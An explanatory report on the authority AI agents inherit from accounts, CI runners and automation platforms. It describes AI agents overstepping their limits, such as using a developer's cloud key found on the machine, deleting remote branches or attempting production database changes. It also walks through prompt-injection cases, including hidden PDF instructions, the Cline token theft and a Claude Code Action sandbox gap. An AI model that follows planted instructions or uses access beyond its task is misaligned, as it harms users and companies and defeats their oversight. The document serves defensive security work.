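# What AI agents can reach through tools already installed on a system

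## Permission, authority and what an agent inherits

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, often including a command line. It runs under an account on the computer, and the operating system treats the agent's actions as that account's actions. The agent can therefore use whatever the account can use, whether or not the task requires it. Some programs on a typical work machine also act on other machines by starting build jobs, running stored workflows, opening remote sessions or joining private networks, so the agent's reach depends on them too. Most of the terms for describing that reach come from older research on ordinary programs.

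Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test on her laptop. The agent has to read the test and the code behind it, change a few files and run the test again. If it runs under her own account, it can also use:

- every file she can open, including her other projects and any mail on the disk
- environment variables and configuration files, where cloud keys and database passwords often sit
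- a saved token that can read and write the company's code repository
- her keys for logging in to other machines
- the laptop's network connections, including the company's internal services
- every program she has installed, with whatever accounts those programs are already signed in to

According to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), many frameworks for agent "skills" (add-on packages of instructions and scripts) run directly on the user's machine, which gives each skill access to the machine's environment variables, credential files and network.

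The token and the keys are standing credentials, meaning passwords, keys or tokens that stay valid between tasks. The developer set them up so that she would not have to keep logging in, and they work equally well for any program running as her. A company might instead run the agent under a service account, which is an account meant for software rather than a person. The agent then cannot reach her mail, but its access is still not tailored to the task, because every run under that account has the same rights. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) makes this point about accounts for particular programs.

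Nothing so far involves privilege escalation, which means gaining rights beyond those intended for an account. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), Hardik Goel of Microsoft assumes throughout that the machines and services work as designed. He still finds many problems, which come from rights that somebody granted.

### Permission and authority

A permission is an action that the system directly allows an account to take. Authority is everything the account can bring about, directly or through other programs and accounts. The two words mean nearly the same thing in everyday English. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) gave them these separate senses, adapting an earlier distinction by Bishop and Snyder, and Mark Miller's thesis *Robust Composition* (2006) developed the idea.

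In Miller's example, Alice has permission to write to a password file. Bob does not, but he has permission to send Alice messages, and she writes whatever text he asks for into the file. Bob therefore has the authority to write to the file, although no access list shows it. His authority depends on his permission to message Alice, her permission to write to the file, and her behaviour.

Alan Karp gave a more familiar example in the mailing-list thread *Permity* (2026). Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds a site's home page. But the server shows the contents to anyone who asks, so every visitor has the authority to see them. Someone who looked only at permissions might wrongly conclude that the file was a good place for secrets. Karp added that a user's authority changes when the program they interact with changes its behaviour, even if the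 user's permissions stay the same.

A list of permissions therefore understates what an account can cause. On the laptop, the list would show that the account may write to the code repository, but not that each change triggers a CI runner, a machine that automatically builds, tests or deploys the code. Goel notes that the workflows on such machines often hold production credentials that the agent's own environment lacks. If a colleague gives the runner a new deployment job, the agent's authority grows without any change to the laptop.

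Miller put the relation in terms of sets. Let EP be the permissions an account will eventually hold and EA the authority it will eventually have. Then

EP ⊆ EA,

since anything an account may do directly is also something it can bring about, while the converse fails. He calls an analysis "unsafe" if it can approve an arrangement that in fact lets Bob reach something he should not, and every analysis of permissions alone is unsafe in this sense. EA would give the right answer, but computing it exactly is intractable, because it depends on what every program along the way will do. The practical course is to compute a larger set that is certain to contain EA. One such set, TA, uses only the pattern of permissions and assumes that every program passes along anything it can. If an effect is missing from TA, the account cannot cause it by legitimate means. If the effect is present, the answer is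 only "maybe". Taking the known behaviour of some programs into account gives a tighter set, BA, with

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA.

In *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016), Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal definitions of these notions in a small programming calculus. Calculating such bounds for real accounts and networks is a separate subject.

A program's behaviour can also limit what its callers can do. Miller describes a "caretaker", a small program that forwards a user's requests to a resource until the owner switches it off. The user has permission to call the caretaker but never to use the resource directly. Similarly, if an agent can reach a database only through a program with three fixed queries, its authority over the data is limited to those queries, however broad the program's own permissions are.

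### Authority nobody has to ask for

Most of what the agent inherits on the laptop is ambient authority, which a program has because of where or as whom it runs, without presenting a grant for the particular action. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, who use "authority" more loosely for any access to a resource, compare it to a world where doors have no keys and open for anyone on the right list. Unix file permissions work like this. A program requests to open a file by name, without specifying which right it is using or why, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under.

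*Paradigm Regained* illustrates this problem with two standard Unix programs, cp and cat, that can both copy a file. Because cp receives the two file names as text, it has to run with the user's right to open any file the user might name. cat can do the same job with two files that the shell has already opened, so it needs no access to any others. In practice, cat still runs with all of the user's authority. So does Solitaire, which needs little more than a window to draw in but could read the player's email without breaking any of the system's rules.

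### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the classic failure of this arrangement in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). He calls the story nearly true and places it about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's engineers wanted a compiler to record statistics on how people used it, so they gave it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The compiler passed that name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

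Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output into other directories, but users had good reasons to want that. It could check for the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the check whenever a new one was added. The code that wrote the output was correct until someone gave the compiler the licence, and catching the problem in advance would have meant examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

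Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one set of rights from the user who ran it and another from its licence, and no way to specify which set to use for a given file. Tymshare added a way to choose between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The user would then have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file could not provide one for it.

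*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of the two masters to coding agents. One master is the person who installed the agent, and the other is whatever outside text or tool description the agent read last. On the laptop, that text might be a library's documentation or a comment on a bug report. Prompt injection is text in such material that causes an agent to follow someone else's instructions.

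Much of this matches Hardy's story. The program is legitimate and has no bug in the usual sense. The outsider needs no rights over the target, because the deputy's own rights are enough. Every access check passes because the account has the required right. In SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), Nik Kale imagines an agent that reads a PDF to summarise it and follows instructions hidden in the file to change the email address on a customer's account. The agent's credentials are valid, narrow and short-lived, but they establish only who is making the request, not whether anybody asked for it.

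The parallel is inexact in two ways. Tymshare's compiler drew some of its authority from the user, whereas an agent that reads a planted comment draws all of its authority from the developer and none from whoever wrote the comment. The compiler also took only a file name from the user, but an agent can take both the action and its target from what it reads, so there is no finite list of file-writing routines for an engineer to inspect, even in principle.

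The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), describes language models as an "inherently confusable deputy" because they do not distinguish between data and instructions in the text they receive, and training or labelling only adds that distinction on top. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the agency's advice to reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection, and to consider whether a language model belongs in a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

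Capabilities would help less with an agent than they did with the compiler. Miller, Yee and Shapiro warn that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confused deputies but doesn't guarantee it, because a program that tries every capability it holds until one works is still vulnerable. An agent can fail in the same way if it chooses which credentials to use after reading text from strangers.

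*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for cases where an authenticated user lacks a right that the agent holds. For example, an employee with no access to the salary database might ask an agent that has access to list everyone's pay. Such cases matter most for agents that many people share. On a single developer's laptop, the user and the agent have the same rights, and the danger comes from text written by third parties.

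### Least privilege and general-purpose tools

The standard answer to excess access is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They said its main purpose was to limit the damage from accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Miller points out that the principle could mean least permission or least authority, which differ enormously. A service account whose only permission is to start jobs on a powerful automation system satisfies least permission, but still has excess authority through the jobs it can start.

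The principle is easy to apply when the job is known in advance. A program that prints payslips needs the payroll table and a printer. But fixing a failing test might require one file or forty, a new package, or a look at the database schema, and nobody knows which until the agent starts. Command-line access covers all of these with one permission. It also covers everything else the account can do, for the same reason that cp needs access to every file its user might name. Without a command line, a coding agent couldn't run the test. Goel treats shell access as essential to such an agent and says the problem is the authority around it, which deployers often leave unconstrained.

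Restricting which tools an agent has helps only partly. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) gives the example of a support agent with a refund tool. Access to the tool establishes that the agent can issue refunds, but not whether a particular refund is proper, given its amount and the account receiving it. A system that accepts any well-formed request leaves that decision to the model. *Agent libOS* (2026) separates the two questions, with one check for whether a process may request an operation on a resource and another for the limits of the current task.

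Written instructions cannot replace either check. Telling a model that it is a research analyst may influence what it proposes, but according to *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), such a role prompt does not set an enforceable boundary. If the agent has a tool that can place trades, only a control outside the model can reliably stop it from placing one.

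Isolation is one such control, and it deals with part of the list at the start. A container or virtual machine can keep the agent away from the developer's mail and her other projects. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that a sandbox may protect the host without preventing misuse of remote services that the agent reaches with legitimate credentials. A repository token placed in the container keeps its authority. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends replacing such credentials with grants for a single task, each stating the resource, the operation, any limits on values, an expiry date, whether the holder may pass it on, and what approval it needs. Somebody still has to write those grants before the work begins or approve them during it.

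An agent's authority depends on its configuration, so the product's name alone is a poor guide to it. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has three modes: one that asks for approval, one that handles approvals for the user, and one with full access. *AuthorityLens* (2026) measures authority separately for each configuration because the differences can be fundamental.

### Attack, error and the agent's own pursuit of its task

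Access beyond what the task requires does no harm until something uses it. This can happen in three ordinary ways, all of them possible on the laptop.

The first is an attack, such as when someone plants text in a bug report and the agent follows it as an instruction, using the repository token to do something the developer never wanted. A stolen credential would also count, even without prompt injection.

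An agent can cause damage by mistake, without any attacker. For example, it might take a database named in a configuration file for a disposable test copy and clear the tables before running a test. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described this kind of mistake as misjudging the "blast radius", where the agent thinks a resource exists only for testing when other people share it.

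In the remaining case, the agent understands the task but goes too far in pursuing it. For example, if a test fails because the agent cannot reach a service, the agent might search the system, find the developer's cloud key and use it. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, meaning initiative beyond what the user authorised. Its examples include deleting remote code branches and attempting changes to a production database. Experiments are needed to measure how often agents do this, though in one small trial by Goel, an agent used the command line in four out of ten runs when simple file tools would have been enough.

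The causes call for different remedies. Filtering out planted instructions does not help when a database is mislabelled, and better labels will not stop an agent from using a key it knows belongs to someone else. Anthropic also lists a fourth cause, a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own, which the company said in March 2026 it did not currently see in practice. Anthropic's defence in all four cases is to block the action. A deployer who removes the cloud key from the agent's environment blocks every action that depends on that key, whatever the cause.

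## CI runners and the rights of the jobs they run

The coding agent on the developer's laptop can trigger CI runners by changing the company's repository. What the agent can do through them depends on the jobs they run.

GitHub Actions, run by the code-hosting site GitHub, is among the most widely used CI services. *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) cites GitHub's figure of 71 million jobs a day, up from about 23 million in early 2024.

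### One job from start to finish

A workflow is a file in the repository that lists jobs and the events that start them. Each job is a series of steps, and each step is either a command or an "action", a reusable program, often from outside the company. Suppose one of the company's workflows builds its product and deploys it to the cloud whenever the main branch changes, and the agent pushes its fix for the failing test to that branch.

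The push triggers this workflow. Others run on a schedule or start when someone requests them, comments on a bug report, or opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change.

GitHub then looks for an idle runner whose labels match those in the workflow file. According to GitHub's *Requirements for self-hosted runner machines*, a job without a match waits for up to 24 hours and then fails. The runner may be a virtual machine that GitHub supplies (hosted) or a machine that the company registered itself (self-hosted).

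Before a job begins, GitHub creates a token for it, GITHUB_TOKEN, which works only on the workflow's own repository. The token starts with the default permissions for the enterprise, organisation or repository. GitHub then applies any changes the workflow file makes, first for the whole workflow and then for the particular job. Finally, if a pull request from a fork (someone else's copy of the repository) triggered the workflow, GitHub reduces write permissions to read, unless an administrator has chosen otherwise.

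A workflow cannot set these permissions for a single step, so every step in a job shares them. *Granite* (2025), a paper on enforcing them more finely, counts 16 types of repository content that they cover. GitHub says that an action can use the token even if the workflow does not pass the token to it. A third-party action that only formats a test report therefore has the same access to the repository as a step in the same job that publishes a release.

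The job may also receive secrets, which are passwords and keys that administrators store with GitHub for an organisation, a repository or an environment. An environment is a named deployment target such as "production", and only jobs that reference it can get its secrets. To deploy, the job may take on a cloud role, a set of rights in the company's cloud account.

Which networks a job can reach depends on the machine that runs it. A hosted runner normally connects from outside the company's network, though some companies give it access with a reusable key for a mesh VPN. A self-hosted runner is on whatever network its owner chose, and GitHub advises owners to consider which sensitive services it can reach.

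The job's GitHub token expires when the job finishes, and lasts at most six hours on a hosted runner or 24 hours on a self-hosted one. But anything the job deployed or changed outside the runner stays in place.

### Starting a job and changing what it does

The agent had permission to write to a repository, and its push led to a deployment. If it had changed the build script, the runner would have run the new version with the same token, secrets and cloud role. GitHub therefore warns that any user with write access to a repository has read access to all the secrets configured there. In Miller's terms, the agent has authority over those credentials without permission to use any of them.

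A company can protect the workflow files with GitHub's code owners feature, which requires a designated person to approve changes to them. But the job also runs tests, build scripts and the packages on the project's dependency list. An agent that is allowed to edit any of these can still influence what the job does.

Permission only to start a job often gives less access. If the job always runs the same reviewed code on the same input, whoever starts it gets only that job's result. But many jobs take input from whoever starts them, such as the version to deploy or the text of a bug report, and what that person or agent can do then depends on how the job handles the input. For self-hosted runners, GitHub recommends assuming that anyone who can start a workflow has access to the runner's environment.

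GitHub gives a normal workflow started by a pull request from a fork a read-only token and no secrets, because the workflow may run a stranger's code. Houwing recounts that this also prevented maintainers from labelling such pull requests automatically. In 2020 GitHub added another trigger, `pull_request_target`, which runs the workflow from the original repository with secrets and a token that can write. The trigger is safe only if the workflow never executes the stranger's code.

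Jobs can also start other jobs. GitHub limits this to prevent accidental loops: most events that a job causes with its own token don't start new runs, so a job that pushes a change won't start the workflow for pushes. Two kinds of event that explicitly request a run are exempt. The rule covers only the job's own token. Some jobs also hold a personal access token, which *Granite* describes as long-lived and valid for several repositories, and a job can use it to start jobs in other repositories.

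### An agent that edits code for a runner

The agent on the laptop never logs in to the runner and sees none of its secrets. Putting the agent in a container does not help, because the runner executes the agent's code later, outside that container. The main safeguard is review of the change, if the company requires it.

A rule requiring approval of pull requests may not ensure that a person reviews them. GitHub workflows could originally approve pull requests, and their approval satisfied a rule requiring one approval. Houwing reports that GitHub added a setting to prevent this in 2022 but continued to allow it by default to avoid breaking existing workflows.

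An honest mistake can open a runner to outsiders, as happened at the data company Snowflake. On 18 June 2026, a change co-authored by GitHub's Copilot Autofix, an AI tool that proposes repairs to code, introduced a flaw into a workflow in one of Snowflake's public repositories. The flaw let anyone who opened an issue there run commands on the runner. *How Copilot Created & Red Agent Found a CI/CD Bug* (Nagli, 2026) describes how a testing agent from the security company Wiz found the flaw five days later and confirmed that it led to sensitive data in Snowflake's internal Jira, a system for tracking work. Snowflake repaired the workflow on the day Wiz reported the flaw, replaced the exposed credential and concluded from its audit logs that nobody else had used the access.

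Nagli works for Wiz, and the article promotes the company's product, but it gives specific dates and details of the repair. The coding tool could expose Jira without having access to it, just by contributing to a file that a runner with access would later execute.

### An agent that runs as a job step

An agent can also work inside the job, for example to review pull requests or sort bug reports. It then has the job's rights while deciding what to do, and nobody reviews its decisions before they take effect unless the workflow requires review. In a public repository, it also reads text that anyone with a GitHub account can post.

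*GitInject* (2026), a paper on prompt injection in CI, lists what such an agent typically inherits: the repository token, the ability to post public comments, a command line on the runner and, in some configurations, the ability to start further workflows. Microsoft (2026) adds that the runner may also hold cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys for outside services, depending on the workflow.

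Restricting one of the agent's tools may leave the same secrets within reach of another. Microsoft's researchers found this in Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which runs the Claude model inside a CI job. Anthropic had provided a sandbox for the command line and removed credentials from its environment, but the file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox and could still reach the credentials. Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files in a release on 5 May.

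Microsoft recommends the "Agents Rule of Two", under which a workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An agent that sorts bug reports has to read strangers' text and post labels, so it should have no access to secrets. A deployer can check compliance from the configuration, without predicting how the model will respond to a given text.

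GitHub's own product for running agents in CI, Agentic Workflows, follows a similar design. The agent's job is read-only by default, and separate jobs with their own permissions make any changes. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections do not cover custom jobs or write permissions granted directly. Read access alone can still expose private data. Levi's *GitLost* shows that an agent started from a public repository could disclose data from the same organisation's private repositories.

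### The Cline case

Cline makes an open-source AI coding assistant. In December 2025 its maintainers added a workflow that ran Claude on every new issue in their repository, so users would get a first response without waiting for a person. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, the agent could run shell commands and write and edit files, and any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue.

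A separate workflow, which published a test version of Cline every night, held the publishing credentials. But it shared a build cache, where jobs leave files for later jobs to reuse, with the agent's workflow, so the agent's job could affect the publishing job without having its credentials. Security researcher Adnan Khan, who disclosed the weakness on 9 February 2026, pointed out that the nightly credentials had the same access as those for production releases. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* records that the maintainers merged a fix about 30 minutes after his disclosure and deleted the vulnerable workflows the same day.

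On 17 February, somebody used a still-valid publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool that installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' machines. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the version was available for about eight hours and users downloaded it roughly 4,000 times. Cline found no other changes in it. A researcher at the security company Endor Labs considered the overall impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service.

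The Hacker News attributes the theft of the token to the weakness Khan had described, while AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* says only that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited it. Either way, deleting the workflows was not enough, because the publishing token was a standing credential that kept working without them. After the unauthorised release, the maintainers revoked the token, published a clean version and changed their publishing system to support short-lived credentials.

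### What survives from one job to the next

The Cline jobs could influence each other through storage outside the runner. On some runners, the machine itself is another such route.

| Runner | What the next job finds on the machine | What else can carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted by GitHub | A clean virtual machine | Caches, saved build files, and changes to the repository or cloud |
| Self-hosted, persistent | Whatever the previous job left, including files, software and credentials | The same, and the machine may serve several repositories |
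| Self-hosted, temporary | A clean machine only if the owner has wiped it | The same, and each new machine usually has the same network access |

A job on a GitHub-hosted runner cannot compromise the machine beyond its own run, and GitHub says it cannot access any information there except what GitHub or the workflow provided. Persistent self-hosted runners lack these guarantees, so untrusted code in one job can alter the machine for every later job. If an organisation shares the runner among repositories, those later jobs may belong to other teams. For this reason, GitHub says public repositories should almost never use self-hosted runners. Private repositories are also at risk from anyone who can read the code, because readers can generally fork the repository and open a pull request.

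Companies keep persistent runners so that jobs can reuse files instead of fetching them again. Microsoft's *Manage runners* mentions keeping downloaded packages and large datasets between jobs. Leaving files on the machine also creates the danger.

A temporary, or "ephemeral", runner runs one job, and GitHub then removes it from its list of available runners. The owner is responsible for wiping the machine. If the owner reuses it without wiping it, data from the previous job may be left for the next one. Some owners instead destroy an ordinary runner after each job, but GitHub warns that this cannot guarantee that the runner runs only one job. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* recommends using ephemeral runners and destroying their environment after each job.

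None of this limits a job while it is running. A new machine on the company's internal network can reach the same services as the machine it replaced.

### How common broad job rights are

Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, analysed 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories. They found that 99.8% of the workflows had read and write access to the repository, although they judged read access sufficient. Of the repositories, 97% ran at least one action from a creator GitHub had not verified, and 18% ran at least one with missing security updates.

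In February 2023, GitHub made the workflow token read-only by default for new organisations, but existing ones kept their old settings (GitHub, 2023). Two repositories with identical workflow files can therefore give their jobs different rights, depending on when they were created and whether an administrator has since changed the default.

*An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) checked workflows from projects in three programming languages against a set of recommended practices and found that 71.2% declared no token permissions. The paper treats this omission as giving the job full write access, which is no longer true of newer repositories. A deployer cannot learn a job's rights from these workflow files and has to look up the repository's settings.

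The same paper found that more serious problems were much rarer. 4.7% of workflows broke its rule against inserting secrets directly, and 5.8% used an action from a branch, which the action's owner can change at any time. It found no violations of its rule on privileged triggers for forks.

Such counts depend heavily on how weaknesses are defined. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) ran several security scanners on the same 596 workflows and found that they differed widely in the kinds and number of weaknesses they reported, because their developers had interpreted the weaknesses differently. A clean result from one scanner is therefore weak evidence that a workflow is safe. None of these studies measured how many workflows contain an AI agent or what rights those agents have.

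### Narrowing the token, the secrets and the cloud role

The simplest setting is the token's default permissions, which GitHub recommends limiting to read access to repository contents, with more granted to individual jobs that need it. On the company's repository, the test job then couldn't change code, but a separate release job could. However, every step in the release job would share its wider rights, and the setting doesn't affect secrets or cloud roles, which have their own controls. It also doesn't fully separate jobs from one another. Houwing cites 2024 work by Khan showing that even a job with a read-only token and no secrets could affect release jobs through the shared cache.

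An approval gate makes a job wait for a person. The company can put its deployment credentials in the "production" environment and name up to six people or teams as reviewers, and the job gets those secrets only after one of them approves. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* sets out several gaps:

- One approval is enough, and a reviewer can approve a job that she started herself unless the company turns on the setting that prevents this.
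- Administrators can bypass the gate by default.
- On the Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers are available only for public repositories.
- Self-hosted runners do not isolate the job, so GitHub advises treating environment secrets there like any others.

The first gap matters more with agents because, if the developer is a reviewer and the agent works under her account, GitHub cannot distinguish the agent's approval from hers. Preventing self-review requires approval from a second account, but the person using it still has to understand what the job will do.

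For cloud access, the company can replace its stored key with OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another. In the exchange described in GitHub's *OpenID Connect*, an administrator first tells the cloud provider which workflows may use a given role. When a job runs, GitHub issues it a signed statement of its repository, branch, environment and other details. The provider checks these against the administrator's conditions and, if they match, returns a token that works only for that job.

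The conditions determine how much this helps. On GitHub, they can specify an organisation, a repository, a branch or an environment. If the company specifies only its organisation, a job in any of its repositories can take on the role, including a repository that an agent can edit. If the condition names the "production" environment, the approval gate also protects the role. In either case, the job has all the role's rights while it runs, so a role that can delete databases remains dangerous even if its token expires within minutes.

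Old credentials also keep working after short-lived ones are introduced, until somebody removes them. After the Cline release, the Endor Labs researcher, quoted by The Hacker News, advised package maintainers to turn on the newer method and disable publishing with traditional tokens.

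## Automation platforms and stored connections

An automation platform is software that runs stored workflows or administrative jobs across other systems. Unlike CI runners, which mostly handle code, these platforms can reach almost anything a company uses. Workflow builders such as n8n and Microsoft's Power Automate link services, so that a new order in one system can create an invoice in another. Administrative job systems such as Red Hat's Ansible Automation Platform maintain large numbers of servers.

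Automation platforms depend on stored connections, each of which combines a saved credential with the details of the service it opens. The platform uses the connection to sign in whenever a workflow needs that service. An agent with access to the platform may be able to use these connections even if its own machine holds no credentials for those services.

### One workflow run

Suppose a finance manager at the developer's company builds a workflow in n8n. It takes a customer's name, looks up that customer's unpaid invoices in the accounting system and posts the list to Slack, the company's chat service. While building the workflow, he signs in to the accounting system once, and n8n stores the resulting credential. He then shares the workflow with the developer, who has no account in the accounting system.

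The developer's coding agent can also start the workflow if she connects it to n8n's Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP is a standard for connecting AI models to tools. When the agent starts a run, n8n checks that the developer's account may run the workflow, then queries the accounting system with the manager's credential. The accounting system checks the manager's rights and returns the invoices, with no sign that the developer or her agent was involved.

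What the agent can do here depends on who owns the connection, who may start the workflow, who may edit it, and whose rights the accounting system checks. These are separate settings, often on separate pages.

### Whose rights the target system checks

Platforms use three main arrangements.

| Arrangement | What an agent gains in the target system | Name in the target system's log |
|---|---|---|
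| Caller's rights | At most what the person it works for can already do there | That person |
| Owner's rights | Whatever the workflow can do with the owner's account | The owner, whoever started the run |
| Shared service account | Whatever the workflow can do with the service account | The service account, for every caller |

An agent gets the least access when a workflow runs with the caller's rights. n8n's *End-user credentials* describes a connection template to which each user attaches their own account. A workflow that reads Gmail then reads the inbox of whoever runs it. Only that person can see the data, and the platform's administrators see redacted output. If the finance manager had used this option, the developer's agent would have got no invoices.

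But n8n offers this only on its Enterprise plan, as a preview that it advises against using in production. The default is a "fixed" credential, which uses the same account for everyone. n8n also supports caller's rights only for triggers that let it identify a user, and a schedule is not one of them. Alteryx, which makes data-analysis software, notes that when users supply their own credentials, some may lack write access to the place where a job saves its output, and the job may fail.

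The invoice workflow uses the rights of its owner, the manager. If he is promoted and gains access to payroll, his stored connection may gain it too, without any change to the workflow. The accounting system's log will show his name for every lookup, including those the developer's agent started while the manager was on holiday. To find out who started a lookup, an investigator has to match the log entry with n8n's record of runs. In Power Automate, the owner of a manually started workflow can choose, for each connection, whether users run it with the owner's connection or their own.

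A shared service account keeps automated activity separate from individual users' activity. Alteryx's *Run a Workflow As a Different User* describes a server on which an administrator can set one default account for running workflows. Glean, which sells workplace search and agents, points out that a scheduled agent using a shared account keeps working when employees go on vacation, change roles or reset their passwords. However, the log doesn't show which caller used the account, and the account's rights aren't tailored to any one workflow.

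One workflow can combine these arrangements. In n8n's example, a workflow reads each user's own calendar and then posts to Slack through a shared team account. The privileges that apply can also depend on how a run starts, and Elastic's *Workflow authorization* lists whose privileges apply to each type of run. A deployer therefore has to check every connection in a workflow under every trigger.

### Using a credential without seeing it

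Platforms usually hide stored credentials from the people who use them. n8n's *Share credentials securely* describes a "Can use" role that lets people run and publish workflows with a credential but not see or edit its details. According to n8n's *MCP server tools reference*, the server also strips the sensitive data from any workflow an agent reads, leaving only each credential's ID and name so that the agent can reuse the credential.

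An agent that never receives a key can't leak it in a log or a message, and the owner can withdraw the agent's access without replacing the key. But the accounting system will act on any valid request that carries the key, even if the person who caused the request has never seen it. The developer's agent can therefore retrieve invoices through the stored connection although it has no permission of its own in the accounting system, and searching her laptop for keys would not reveal this.

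The platform can become a confused deputy, using the stored connection's rights to act for a caller. How much the caller can make it do depends on who controls the request.

### Running a workflow and editing it

An agent that is only allowed to run the invoice workflow can look up any customer's unpaid invoices. It can't cancel an invoice or issue a refund, even if the manager's account can, because the workflow has no step for either.

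An agent that can edit the lookup step could replace it with any other operation the manager's credential allows, so the right to edit a workflow usually matters more than the right to run it. n8n's "Can use" role gives nearly as much access as the right to edit, because its holder can build and publish a new workflow that uses the credential.

n8n's *Share with others* describes a partial safeguard. Someone who receives a shared workflow becomes an editor and can use every credential in it, including any that the owner has not shared separately. However, an editor cannot change the steps that use those unshared credentials. The developer's agent could reword the Slack message but could not turn the lookup into a refund. It could still edit earlier steps that supply the lookup's input, so the protection is only as good as the limits on what the locked step accepts.

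The rule is stricter in n8n's team projects. A member can use a personal credential in a project's workflow, but only the credential's owner and people the owner has directly shared it with can run or publish that workflow. Datadog, a monitoring company whose product also runs workflows, similarly requires users to have both permission to run workflows and access to each connection a workflow uses.

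Permission to manage roles or members can be used to gain other permissions. n8n warns that a user who can manage every role can add permissions to their own role, and that a user who can manage members can invite an account they control and make it an administrator. An agent running under an account with either permission may be able to edit any workflow, even if its current role doesn't allow it.

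In n8n, an administrator must turn on MCP access for agents across the whole installation, and someone must then enable it for individual workflows, although agents can see previews of any workflow their user can view. n8n can't restrict an enabled workflow to one agent product. A user who connects an agent by signing in can limit it to certain actions, such as reading workflows without creating or running them. From version 2.47.0, an administrator who makes the installation read-only also stops agents from editing workflows, but agents can still run published ones.

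Testing an n8n workflow can have real effects. The test tool substitutes simulated data for steps that use credentials, but steps that execute commands or write files run normally.

### Administrative job systems

The right to run is enough by itself when a job accepts broad instructions, and this is common in server administration.

Ansible Automation Platform has a central controller that signs in to other machines and changes them. Administrators give it an inventory, which lists the machines, and credentials for them, often with full administrator rights. A playbook, usually kept in a code repository, contains the steps to carry out. A job template combines a playbook with an inventory and credentials. Administrators can let someone run a template without giving that person the credentials or an account on any of the machines.

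Delegating a task through a template is safe if the template is narrow. For example, a junior operator can restart the company's web server without knowing its administrator password. If the template always restarts the same service on the same three machines, an agent working for the operator can only restart that service on those machines.

However, a template can leave choices to whoever starts it, including which machines in the inventory to use and what values to pass to the playbook. Suppose the company keeps one general template that runs any maintenance script on any server, to avoid writing one for each task. Anyone allowed to start it effectively has the controller's rights on every machine in the inventory. Yet the controller's access list shows only that the person can execute one template, and that person isn't on the servers' own access lists.

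The workflow builder Workato also supports connections that run command-line scripts on company machines where its software is installed. It has a separate privilege for creating and managing these connections. A deployer should treat that privilege as administrative access to those machines.

The most direct way to narrow a job is to fix its machines and action in the template. If the person starting the job needs a choice, a short list of accepted values allows less than a free-text field. Separate credentials for test and production servers limit the damage if a template is broader than its author thought. As with CI, the company also has to control who can change the playbooks in the repository.

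The controller records who launched each job, while the servers record a login by the controller's account. An investigator starting from a damaged server needs the controller's records to identify the person or agent responsible.

### Claude Tag as a shared connection

Claude Tag is Anthropic's agent for Slack, released in June 2026 and still in public beta in December. People in a channel give it a task by mentioning @Claude. Claude acts through service accounts that an administrator set up, so everyone in the channel gets the same capability. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) explains that a member with no access to a code repository can therefore ask Claude to read it, provided an administrator has granted the channel that access.

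Anthropic gives two reasons for not simply giving an agent the permissions of the person who calls it. Agents now carry out scheduled work after the person who requested it has logged off, and several people may direct the same task. In Claude Tag, for example, anyone in a channel can redirect a task by replying in its thread, so it's not obvious whose permissions should apply.

Administrators group connections and repositories into "bundles" and attach them to all of Slack, to a workspace or to a channel. Anyone can join a public channel in most Slack workspaces, so Anthropic warns that "the channel's join policy becomes the effective access control". Anthropic recommends keeping powerful credentials in private channels. An administrator can also attach a bundle to every channel whose name fits a pattern. Anyone who can rename a channel can then change what Claude can reach from it.

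If the bundles for a channel and its workspace each include a credential for the same service, Claude uses the channel's. Repository grants add up, so giving a channel a short list of repositories doesn't remove any it inherits from the workspace.

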